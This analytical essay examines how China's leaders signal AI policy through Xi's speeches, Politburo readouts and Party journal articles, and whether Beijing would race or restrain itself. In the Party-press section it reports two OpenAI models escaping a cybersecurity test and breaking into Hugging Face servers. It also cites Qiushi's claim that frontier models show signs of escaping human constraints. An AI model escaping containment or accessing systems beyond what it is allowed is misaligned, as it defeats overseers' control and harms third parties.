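# Would China race or hold back? Reading its leadership's signals on frontier AI

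## How China's leaders signal AI policy, and what is being asked

China has had a national plan for artificial intelligence since 2017, and its leaders want both to gain the advantage in the technology and to keep it under human control. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, presented both aims on 25 April 2025 to the Politburo, the body of about two dozen leaders that he heads. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi explains what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI" and later warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He does not say in the summary what should happen if the two aims conflict.

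China's reasons to race and its reasons to hold back would conflict most sharply if American AI began to improve much faster, for instance because AI systems had taken over AI research. Chinese models already trail the best American ones by some months. Beijing would have to choose, perhaps quickly, and outsiders trying to predict its choice must rely mostly on public texts.

### The terms and the question

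Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at almost everything. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. If that loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

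The Chinese equivalents are ambiguous. The usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this second reading was safe in 2017 but no longer is, because the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a route to AGI, though ChinaTalk finds that they generally don't picture a rapid, software-only loop. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the term for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "intelligence burst". *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a *People's Daily* conversation about why the world is watching superintelligence, treats AGI and superintelligence as separate subjects. An official who calls for AGI is therefore not necessarily calling for superintelligence.

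If US AI progress accelerated sharply enough for Beijing to notice, China's leaders could speed up too, moving money, chips and researchers to frontier models faster than planned. They could stay on their current course of spreading AI through industry and services under the AI Plus programme while pursuing self-reliance in chips. Or they could seek restraint, either by holding back Chinese developers on their own or by offering to accept limits if Washington does the same.

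A government can also call for talks while ordering more computing power, so a proposal for restraint does not rule out a race. Some restrictions are also consistent with racing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, which a government trying to win a race might impose.

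### Who decides

Xi and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee are at the top, followed by Party commissions, then the State Council (China's cabinet) and its ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to this bureaucracy, Sheehan writes that the real power lies with the Party, which works through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. The State Council has issued the large development plans, while ministries and regulators write nearly all the binding rules.

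The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a Party office and a state agency. Xi once chaired its parent commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. The CAC can seriously harm companies. After the ride-hailing firm DiDi listed its shares in New York, the CAC declared that the firm had needed a security review, blocked its app and suspended new registrations, as Asia Society recounts. DiDi eventually delisted.

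Other bodies have narrower roles. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, leads AI Plus. According to Sheehan, the leadership also asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap with the United States, but never announced this. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and much technical testing. The foreign ministry runs AI diplomacy through its arms control department, and the Ministry of State Security helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on where the science is heading, so it would be among the first to interpret news of a sudden American advance.

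That ministry has also served since 2023 as the office of a Party commission on science and technology. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes the change as almost a return to the system's Cold War origins, with central command built for a contested world. It links the change to the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), which mobilises the state, companies and universities behind a technology goal. Such a system should make it easier to speed up, and it would also give the leadership a channel for ordering a stop. Carrying out either order would still take a lot of bargaining between agencies. Eight of them signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which covers a single sector.

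Sheehan also warns that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while more powerful officials often don't have the experience or the wish to talk. This warning applies to all evidence from meetings with foreigners.

### Which sources carry authority

China-watchers have long ranked official statements by who issued them. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Paul Godwin and Alice Miller's 2013 study in the series China Strategic Perspectives, sets out separate rankings for leaders' statements, official protests and *People's Daily* commentary. A single ranking for statements on AI runs roughly as follows, though the order of the third and fourth levels is debatable.

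| Rank | Source | Whose position it carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, five-year plans | The leadership's, after collective drafting |
| 2 | Xi's speeches and Politburo summaries in official media | Xi's, and normally the leadership's consensus |
| 3 | State Council plans, ministry rules and statements | The government's, or one ministry's |
| 4 | Editorials and unsigned commentator articles in the *People's Daily*; on doctrine, editorial articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | The Central Committee's |
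| 5 | Pen-name columns in the *People's Daily*; Xinhua commentary | Editorial staff close to the official line |
| 6 | Signed articles by officials and scholars in Party journals | The author's, within permitted bounds |
| 7 | *Global Times* and other commercial papers | The paper's own |

Foreign reporters often start with the least authoritative Chinese sources. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a *Guardian* headline in which "state media" urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market subsidiary of the *People's Daily* that does not speak for its parent. Such pieces are still useful because they appear quickly, and the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, quoted in the same guide, treats them as a sign of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow.

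Signed articles in Party journals are easy to overrate as evidence of the leadership's view. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscript*, a Party theory journal, printed essays by three experts "for readers' reference". One of them, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026), insists that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness of its own and warns that myths about it could cause strategic misjudgement. Two months later a Jiangsu Party journal published *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (Tang, 2026), by a Peking University dean. It holds that AI already surpasses the strongest human brain in logical rigour and leaves open whether people will keep their lead in intuition. Party editors approved both essays, which shows that disagreement about the nature of AI is permitted and that neither essay can be taken as the leadership's view.

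### How to read a readout

A readout is the official published summary of a meeting. The most useful readouts for studying AI policy come from collective study sessions, which the Politburo holds about every six weeks. At each session, an outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives instructions. The April 2025 readout names the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and notes that he made proposals and that a discussion followed. It omits the proposals and anything that anyone other than Xi may have said, so its appearance of unanimity is not evidence that the members agreed.

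*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a RAND report, explains how the wording of central Party documents is decided. Officials argue in internal channels, where disagreement is allowed. A drafting team receives guidance from the leaders, does research, writes, and revises through many rounds of comment before the Politburo or another senior body approves the text. Part of the work is settling on a *tifa*, a fixed phrase that sums up the decision. In 1986, a group working on political reform debated possible phrases for two days. Once a phrase is public, officials repeat it word for word to show their loyalty, and any change in it implies a change of policy.

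In July 2026 a Xinhua commentator described Xi's aim as AI that develops "upwards and towards good" (向上向善) and benefits humanity. *用善治引领“智能向善”* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a dialogue between two newspaper commentators that September, opens with nearly the same words. The repetition confirms that the phrase is official, but it isn't independent evidence of what Xi believes.

*China watching in the 'New Era'* (Parton, 2022), a guide by an analyst with four decades of practice, recommends comparing each text with those from similar occasions, since language that looks new may be ten years old. It also recommends noting what is absent and reading the passage on problems, which Parton finds more revealing than the praise. In the April 2025 readout, for example, the Chinese text admits "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. That sentence appears in CSIS's *At the 20th collective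 study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese beside an English version, but the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lacks it. The two translations also render the best-known phrase differently, as "win superiority" in CSET's and "gain an advantage" in CSIS's. The Chinese, 赢得优势, can be translated either way, so the English word "superiority" is not enough to show that Xi demanded dominance.

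The order of topics is another clue. Risk appears in the fifth of the six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, after chips, industry and policy support. This is weak evidence on its own, because its meaning depends on where risk appeared in earlier texts. Word counts are even weaker evidence. Wang notes that the Central Party School's newspaper criticised them in 2012, arguing that readers would wrongly dismiss subjects that a text mentions only a few times.

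A harder problem is that many of the phrases are meant to join two conflicting aims. Wang traces the history of one of them, "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全). From 2002 the Party described development as its top priority. In 2014 Xi began to argue for treating development and security as equals, but the leadership's collective documents continued to put development first in the following years. The leadership adopted the "integrated approach" phrase only in 2020. Chinese newspapers in the database that Wang searched used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

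Xi's main image for AI also pairs two aims. In July 2026 he compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster, equates "fast" with development and "steadily" with safety, and says that neither may be neglected. Wording designed to hold two aims together cannot show which one leaders would sacrifice under pressure. Official phrases also change slowly. Xi took six years to change one, while an American acceleration might be over in months.

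Wang says the method can uncover what the Party has decided and sometimes why, but rarely what it will do next. Wang admits to mistaken predictions, citing a news story from days before the 2022 Party Congress which reported that Xi might drop the "development first" slogan. Xi's report to the congress kept the slogan, slightly reworded.

### Costly and cheap signals

Because a statement's wording is often inconclusive, analysts also consider what the sender stands to lose. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backed down. Some burdens come at the start, as when a government builds a licensing or registration system for algorithms. Others come later, as when a state accepts continuing checks on how its data centres use AI chips. A public pledge can also be a costly signal if some audience can punish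 the government for breaking it.

China's system of mandatory registration and testing of models before release is a costly signal, because officials had to build it and companies bear delays and expense. But it proves commitment only to the system's purpose, which Sheehan says was control of political content for most of the system's history. The CAC has begun to cover other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, only in the past two years or so. The rules are good evidence that Beijing will burden its AI companies to keep information under control, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a frontier model while an American rival pulled ahead.

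In July 2026, Xi called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". He could say this and change nothing, and no opposition party or free press at home would hold him to it. He may be sincere, but an insincere leader could say the same thing, so the statement doesn't show whether he means it.

Chinese leaders can use the same words to mobilise people at home and to shape China's image abroad. The April 2025 readout uses "controllable" (可控) twice, first for chips and software that China can make without foreign suppliers, and later for AI that is safe and reliable. An official could follow the first instruction by building faster. Abroad, talk of shared safety helps present China as a responsible power and the United States as a selfish one. In July 2026 Xi told foreign guests that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, and CCTV explained that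 the solo meant unilateralism. Beijing is more sparing with words that might bind it. After meeting Xi in November 2026, President Trump announced that the two would do "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail, as jacquesthibs points out.

Chinese leaders' statements on AI sometimes become policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* describes a 2025 meeting at which MIIT took up Xi's call for early warning and emergency response. The ministry proposed safeguards at every stage of AI development, including detecting synthetic media, setting up ethics frameworks and overseeing technology risks. It made these proposals as part of an agenda for building up the industry.

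## Xi Jinping's speeches and the Politburo's sessions on AI

Few texts set out Xi's or the Politburo's line on AI, and most are short. The Politburo held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. The 2025 session is the only one on AI in *People's Daily* Online's list, which covers October 2022 to April 2026 but omits the thirteenth session. Xi also touched on AI in January 2026 at a session on "future industries".

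| Date | Occasion | Main audience | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session on the state of AI | Politburo, then officials | Readout |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the Central Committee | Party and government | Formal decision |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI development and supervision | Politburo, then officials | Readout |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo study session on future industries | Politburo, then officials | Readout, then Xi's speech |
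| 28 April 2026 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Economic officials | A line on AI |
| 17 July 2026 | Keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) | Foreign leaders, scientists, companies | Full speech |
| 30 July 2026 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Economic officials | A sentence on AI |

A readout condenses a speech into about a page, so Xi may have discussed dangers in 2018 or 2025 that the editors left out. His own text is public for January 2026 and the keynote. Some of the apparent growth in his warnings could come from this difference in sources.

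### 2018: speed up, and study the risks

Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who also sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 national plan, lectured at the first session. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua summary, Xi then told the Politburo that faster development of AI would affect whether China could take advantage of a new technological and industrial revolution. He wanted Chinese theorists to be in the "front ranks" and core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He said openly that AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition".

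Two sentences near the end of the summary address risk. They are in the last of the four paragraphs on Xi's remarks, which is mainly about public services, smart cities and policing, and they come a few lines after Xi calls for deeper use of AI in public security. Xi asks officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also calls for research on legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws and ethical principles to ensure AI's "healthy development". The summary does not mention a monitoring system, emergency plans or working with other countries.

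Xi gives detailed instructions on theory, talent, industry and infrastructure, but on risk he mostly asks for study. This is unsurprising for 2018, when the most capable AI systems did narrow tasks and China's AI plan was a year old.

### 2024 and 2025: oversight, warning and emergency response

The Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024 called on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, quote the phrase in *Forum* (Webster, Loke and colleagues, 2025), a collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 study session. The Central Committee's decision gave regulators a mandate of the highest rank, but officials could not tell from the phrase whether the danger was forbidden speech, cyberattacks or loss of control.

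Nine months later the Politburo held its second AI session, and this time the official topic included supervision. Xi's goal was again competitive. The session's best-known phrase is 占领先机、赢得优势 ("seize the initiative and gain the advantage", in the newsletter Sinocism's translation). It opens a sentence in which Xi takes that aim for granted and tells officials that it requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

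According to Xinhua's summary, China needs above all high-end chips and basic software, from which it should build an AI system that is 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable" in CSET's translation), meaning free of foreign dependence. Sinocism called the passage bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in *Forum*, took it as a direct response to American chip controls and to the threat of falling behind, which Chinese leaders probably consider existential.

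Xi also told officials to "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance". In 2018 he had wanted the initiative in science and technology, and by 2025 he wanted it in rule-making too. So an official who writes safety standards can also be helping China compete.

In English translations, Xi calls both the opportunities and the dangers of AI "unprecedented", but the Chinese uses 前所未有 ("never existed before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never encountered before") for the dangers. The difference may be only stylistic. Wagner and Zhou say this was the first time China's leaders had described AI risks in such terms, and they find it unusual for a document at this level to give safety its own paragraph.

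Xi proposed a more concrete remedy than in 2018. He ordered faster work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules, and told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Wagner and Zhou point out that similar mechanisms already existed on paper, in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. Xi was therefore endorsing an idea the bureaucracy had already produced, which makes his order more credible in one respect, because agencies had something to carry out. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected regulatory action soon. Wagner and Zhou were less sure that Xi's words would speed anything up, since the standards agencies already had detailed work plans.

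Nobody outside the session knows which dangers Xi had in mind. Helen Toner of CSET notes that the readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of machine learning focused on computer vision and pattern recognition. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the dangers of frontier AI. The 2025 text is therefore good evidence that Xi regarded AI risk as serious and new, but poor evidence that he worried about losing control of very capable systems.

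The readout ends with foreign policy, which the 2018 summary left out. Xi calls AI an "international public good", offers help to developing countries and asks for a broadly agreed global framework "as early as possible". Sinocism reads this as a clever answer to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. Singer traces the "public good" language to a statement an international group of AI safety scientists made in Venice in 2024. If he is right, a phrase from the safety community reached the Politburo. But Xi used it when discussing shared technology and common rules, and his warning about risk is in a separate paragraph.

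### January 2026: "technology out of control"

Xi's clearest known warning to the Politburo about control came at its January 2026 session, which is easy to miss because AI was not its subject. The lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, heads a state research academy for information and communications technology. In his speech, which *Qiushi* printed about four months later, Xi lists industries that include quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks. Only one industry on the list, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), is plainly a branch of AI.

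Xi tells the Politburo members to prepare for new types of risk, listing first technology getting out of control (技术失控), then breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He repeats word for word the remedy from April 2025, which is technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He wants regulation that manages industry well while leaving it room to innovate.

Xi's language on competition is at least as strong as his language on risk. He says future industries matter for seizing the commanding heights of science and industry. He places China in the world's first tier, level with the leaders in a growing number of fields and ahead in some. For the core technologies that foreigners can still cut off, he calls for 超常规措施 ("extraordinary measures") to solve the problem as soon as possible. Nothing he says about risk in the speech is as urgent; the corresponding instruction is to explore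 effective ways of regulating.

Because the speech covers many industries, 技术失控 ("technology out of control") could refer to biotechnology or brain implants as well as AI. But the speech shows that Xi uses such language with senior Party colleagues as well as foreign guests.

### The July 2026 keynote

Xi gave his keynote on 17 July 2026 to an audience that included heads of state and government, leaders of international organisations, and AI researchers and companies, as the statistics bureau's newspaper 中国信息报 (2026) reported. Xinhua's official English version is *Full text* (Xi, 2026). Two passages are worth comparing with the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026).

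Before this audience, Xi set the goal of "shared prosperity and common security". He recommended open source, openness and sharing, and welcomed the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The keynote doesn't use the phrases 赢得优势 ("gain the advantage") or 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), and it doesn't mention chips. Xi also raised questions that the earlier texts don't, including how people should live with machines once machines begin to think.

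His second of four recommendations concerns risk. He says AI should be a "trusted tool" and that governments should take seriously both its inherent risks and the risks that follow from it. He repeats the 2025 remedy, now as advice to all countries, and goes further by calling on them to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The older term, 可控 ("controllable"), can apply to chips as well as to safe AI, but the new phrase specifies that humans must always be in control, so it is clearly not about supply chains.

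In his next sentence, Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He names no government, but Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, and few in the hall can have doubted that he meant the United States. His firmest statement on human control therefore appears in the same paragraph as a complaint about American restrictions. Both may be sincere, but Xi presents cooperation on safety together with an objection to the policy that most hinders Chinese developers.

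Xi used the image of a horse that must run both fast and steadily. In the English translation, he introduces it by saying that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese is 发展和安全并重, which means giving development and security equal weight. The English wording therefore doesn't prove that Beijing has put safety first, because the greater emphasis on safety comes from the translation.

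The closing passage is the most relevant to an American acceleration. Xi begins with a classical maxim that clear-sighted people change with the times and wise ones adapt to events. In the Chinese text, he then says that the faster AI advances, the more correctly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). His expression for rapid progress, 一日千里 ("a thousand *li* in a day"), uses the same "thousand *li*" as the earlier image of a 千里马 ("thousand-*li* horse").

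This passage is the only one in these texts where Xi explains what should change when AI speeds up. He says that safeguards should improve faster. He does not propose slowing AI progress, and the maxim suggests that he regards it as something governments must adapt to. An official could cite his call for precision in regulation against rules that are too strict or too weak. 失控 has no object in the sentence, so it may mean people losing control of an AI system or, more loosely, the technology and its misuse getting out of hand.

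### What the Politburo tells economic officials

The Politburo's regular meetings on the economy set priorities for ministries and provinces, so one might expect them to include any warning that Xi wanted officials to act on at once. The sentences on AI are brief and nearly identical. In December 2025 Xi told the annual Central Economic Work Conference to deepen and extend AI Plus and to improve AI governance, according to *Qiushi*'s summary of his speech. At its April 2026 meeting, the Politburo called for carrying out AI Plus comprehensively (全面), developing new forms of the "smart economy" and improving AI governance (完善人工智能治理), according to *National Business Daily*'s headline.

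On 30 July, thirteen days after the keynote, the Politburo called for AI Plus to be carried out "in depth" (深入) and changed "governance" to "governance system" (治理体系), according to Yicai, citing Xinhua. The word "system" fits the monitoring and warning arrangements that Xi had ordered, but such a small change is weak evidence. The sentence mentions neither risk nor human control. It appears in a passage about modernising industry, after support for basic research and just before a call for breakthroughs in frontier technologies. The idea of restraint was already in circulation. The day before, *National Business Daily* had run a headline about 1,134 AI researchers who wanted a "brake" mechanism for AI development.

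That same afternoon the Politburo held a study session on defence. A speaker from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture. Xi then told the members to strengthen the military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and to build an "intelligentised" military system step by step (逐步构建智能化军事体系). In Xinhua's summary, the standard for judging the work is fighting capacity. The summary contains no warning about AI or reference to human control.

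An order to use more AI in the armed forces does not contradict the keynote, because commanders can use intelligent weapons while keeping them under human command. But Xi could have used the session, held less than two weeks after Shanghai, to repeat his principle publicly to the people who would have to apply it to weapons. Either he did not do so or Xinhua did not report it.

China's leaders made no larger statement on AI to domestic officials that autumn. According to Xinhua's *20th CPC Central Committee to hold fifth plenary session in October* (2026), the meeting's main subject was to be the Party's self-discipline. Xi continued to discuss AI with foreign leaders. CCTV reported that AI cooperation was a major topic in several of his meetings on 17 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

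### Home and foreign audiences

Much of Xi's vocabulary suggests that he talks about winning to domestic audiences and about safety to foreign ones. He has told the Politburo to gain the advantage, seize commanding heights and make core technologies independent of foreigners, but he said none of this in the keynote. The keynote promises permanent human control, which none of the domestic texts in the table do.

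The division is much less clear for the warnings and the remedies. Xi gave the Politburo the order for monitoring, warning and emergency response fifteen months before he recommended these measures to the world. He also spoke in January of technology getting out of control, before he used similar words in Shanghai. A purely diplomatic message would probably have been addressed to foreigners first and to a domestic audience later or never. Xinhua also released the full text of the keynote in Chinese the same day, so domestic readers could see it.

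Xi gives the Politburo and foreign audiences different reasons for the same safeguards. In January he told the Politburo that good regulation would create a favourable environment for innovation and industry. In Shanghai he told foreign guests that it would help AI serve humanity. If the domestic reason guides officials, they have grounds to drop a safeguard when it hinders China's development more than it protects it.

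### Whether the language of risk has grown stronger

Xi's warnings about AI became more specific or more serious between 2018 and 2025, and again in 2026. In 2018 he spoke of "potential risks", and in 2025 of dangers never before encountered. In 2026 he spoke of technology getting out of control, of keeping it permanently under human control, and of measures to prevent the loss of that control.

This trend deserves less weight because the two strongest texts are full speeches, while the texts from 2018 and 2025 are summaries. The space given to danger also grew less than commentary on the 2025 session suggests. The 2025 summary has two sentences on safety, the same number as in 2018, but they are more practical and have their own paragraph.

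Xi's proposed remedy has hardly changed. In April 2025 he told officials to build (构建) a system for monitoring, warning and emergency response. In January 2026 he repeated the instruction, and in July he asked all countries to promote building (推动构建) such a system. The repetition may only show that the phrase has become a fixed formula, or it may mean that the system was still unfinished. In either case, Xi has described the danger in stronger terms without giving stronger instructions, at least in public. Wagner and Zhou judged that the 2025 session amplified China's position on safety without redirecting it, and the same is true of most of what he has said since.

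Xi's language about winning has also grown stronger. In 2018 he wanted China in the front ranks, in 2025 he wanted it to gain the advantage, and in 2026 he authorised extraordinary measures on core technologies. Together with his warnings, this suggests he believes China has more to gain and more to lose from AI, which gives him reasons to hurry as well as reasons for care. An analyst who looked only at the warnings would conclude that he was becoming more cautious.

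### Whether any text contemplates slowing down

None of these texts contains an order to slow AI development, a threshold beyond which developers should stop, or a condition for holding back a model. Four phrases come close enough to need checking.

In 2025 Xi called for "healthy and orderly" development, which could justify restraining a particular company or product. But in the same sentence he also invoked the new whole-nation system and self-reliance, and a few lines later he told officials to face China's shortcomings and redouble their efforts. The horse metaphor used in 2026 likewise calls for speed as well as steadiness.

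In the January 2026 speech, the instruction to control the pace of development (把握发展节奏) comes closest to a signal of restraint. CSIS translates the session's headline as a call to "pursue steady progress". But Xi says the pace should depend on national strategic needs, the maturity of the technology, and the resources available to support it, and he does not list danger as a factor. He wants officials to do the easy things before the hard ones, and he warns local governments against copying fashionable projects and burning money. His concern is waste, which China has seen in other industries that many provinces entered at once.

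Emergency response (应急响应) is the remaining candidate, and the most interesting. A working system would presumably let officials shut down an AI service that was already causing serious harm. Using it to hold back research because the next model might be dangerous would be a much larger step, and Xi has not publicly suggested it.

The absence is fairly strong evidence about his policy in ordinary times, because it runs across eight years, several kinds of meeting and two very different audiences. It is weaker evidence about an emergency, because Xi does not discuss recursive self-improvement or a sudden American lead in any of these texts. If he had considered pausing on condition that Washington did too, he would have had little reason to tell provincial officials in advance. His public guidance to them is the closing passage of the keynote, and an official who followed it during an American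 acceleration would tighten the safeguards and keep building.

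## What Party journals and senior officials say about losing control of AI

Xi has called for measures against loss of control but has not said in public what such a loss would look like or how bad it could be. A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was much more explicit. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, which covers the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

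### The *Qiushi* article

The article appeared in a column called "Focus on AI" (关注人工智能) on 16 November, in the journal's twenty-second issue of the year. The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), may be a pen name. If the journal's staff write under it, the piece reflects the official line more closely than an ordinary signed article does, though much less closely than an editorial.

The warning about survival takes up one sentence in a long argument for international cooperation. Qing Yuan begins by arguing that AI is hard to regulate because it keeps changing. According to the article, advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution", and the usual assessment methods cannot predict what they will be able to do. The article then lists dangers that cross borders, starting with faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems, both of which it dates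 to 2026. Autonomous weapons come next, since they leave commanders less time to decide and could turn a software error into a wider war. The list ends with loss of control, which the article calls "more alarming still".

Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage these dangers alone, and devotes the rest of the article to the obstacles to cooperation. A few rich states hold 87% of large models and 91% of venture investment in the field, according to World Bank figures that the article cites. Qing Yuan says that negotiations on standards take years, and that "individual countries" repeatedly impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, which makes it harder to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. This last point is a familiar Chinese complaint about Washington, and the article's warning about AI also serves to support it.

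Qing Yuan's remedies start from the four recommendations in Xi's July keynote and include a flexible framework with several levels, built up gradually. The first specific proposal is to use technology to speed up governance, through faster work on trustworthy AI and on identifying risks. A government could also keep rules from lagging behind technology by slowing the technology down, but the article does not call for this, as jacquesthibs also notes.

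### "Explosion" or "burst"

Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst". 爆炸 is the usual word for what a bomb does, while people use 爆发 for volcanoes, epidemics and sudden booms. A writer who wanted the technical term could have used 智能爆炸 instead. Yu Huashen uses it in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), an essay on existential risk for the website Sina Finance, for the stage at which automated researchers compress ten years of progress into one or less. When Yang wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript* about the 爆发 of deep learning, he plainly meant that the field had taken off.

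There are also reasons to prefer "explosion". Chinese biologists call the Cambrian explosion a 爆发, so the translation is valid. Qing Yuan describes AI as able to improve through its own iterations, which is close to recursive self-improvement. But Qing Yuan never says that AI systems would do the research that produces their successors, so the phrase need not mean an intelligence explosion in the technical sense.

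The warning about human survival is the same in either translation, but the cause of the danger differs. If Qing Yuan meant an explosion, a leading Party journal has described the event that an American acceleration might set off, and its readers would have reason to fear an American breakthrough even if Washington had no hostile intent. If Qing Yuan meant a burst, the danger comes from rapid progress in general, including China's own. The looser reading, a burst, fits the text slightly better, and it would be unwise to base a forecast of Beijing's behaviour on the stronger one.

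### How much weight the article carries

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who wrote the guide to China's AI bureaucracy, says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The idea already existed at a lower level. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces it to the cyberspace regulator's safety frameworks and to an expert commentary on the regulator's website that mentioned threats to human survival. Qing Yuan's article is new because it brings the idea from documents for specialists into a journal for Party officials of every kind.

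The opposing view is that the article gives the journal's own opinion and signals no change of policy. The rest of the column supports this. In the same issue, the philosopher Zhou Guoping's *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026) describes AI as a man-made machine, not a new species. Zhou sees no sign that AI will become conscious, and doubts that machine learning can ever make a discovery on the scale of Newton's or Einstein's. Both essays can be right about consciousness, since a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. But if Zhou is right about discovery, AI research by AI systems would reach a limit, and an intelligence explosion would be much less likely. Editors announcing a new doctrine would probably not have printed the two essays together.

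*Qiushi* published the article three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The journal comes out twice a month on fixed dates, so an issue was due that day anyway. The editors may have chosen the subject with the summit in mind, but nothing in the article shows that they did.

### How the idea spread through the Party press

On 19 July, two days after Xi's keynote, *Qiushi*'s website published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), an unsigned commentary on his image of AI as a horse. It lists biased algorithms, filter bubbles, misuse of data and wider gaps in development as risks, but not loss of control.

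Five days later the site ran *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), in which Zhong Yan asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. By then OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Zhong Yan opens by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened. He or she explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, then contrasts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control with Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong Yan sides with those who consider the risk real.

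Zhong Yan is just as firm that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong Yan asks leading companies to proceed prudently and add guardrails, and blames the incident on an American approach that leaves too much to the market. An accident at an American company thus made the danger easier to discuss in China and to treat as an American failing.

In August the *People's Daily* printed *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026), by Chen Boliang and Li Minrong of a Fujian research centre on Xi's thought. They warn that technology getting out of control could wipe out the gains from speed in an instant. They also warn against falling behind in a field where the winner takes all and one slow step can leave a country at a disadvantage. They don't say which danger is worse. They reuse the July commentary's formula, that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless,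 and repeat a long sentence on core technologies almost word for word. Because of this overlap, the two articles should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

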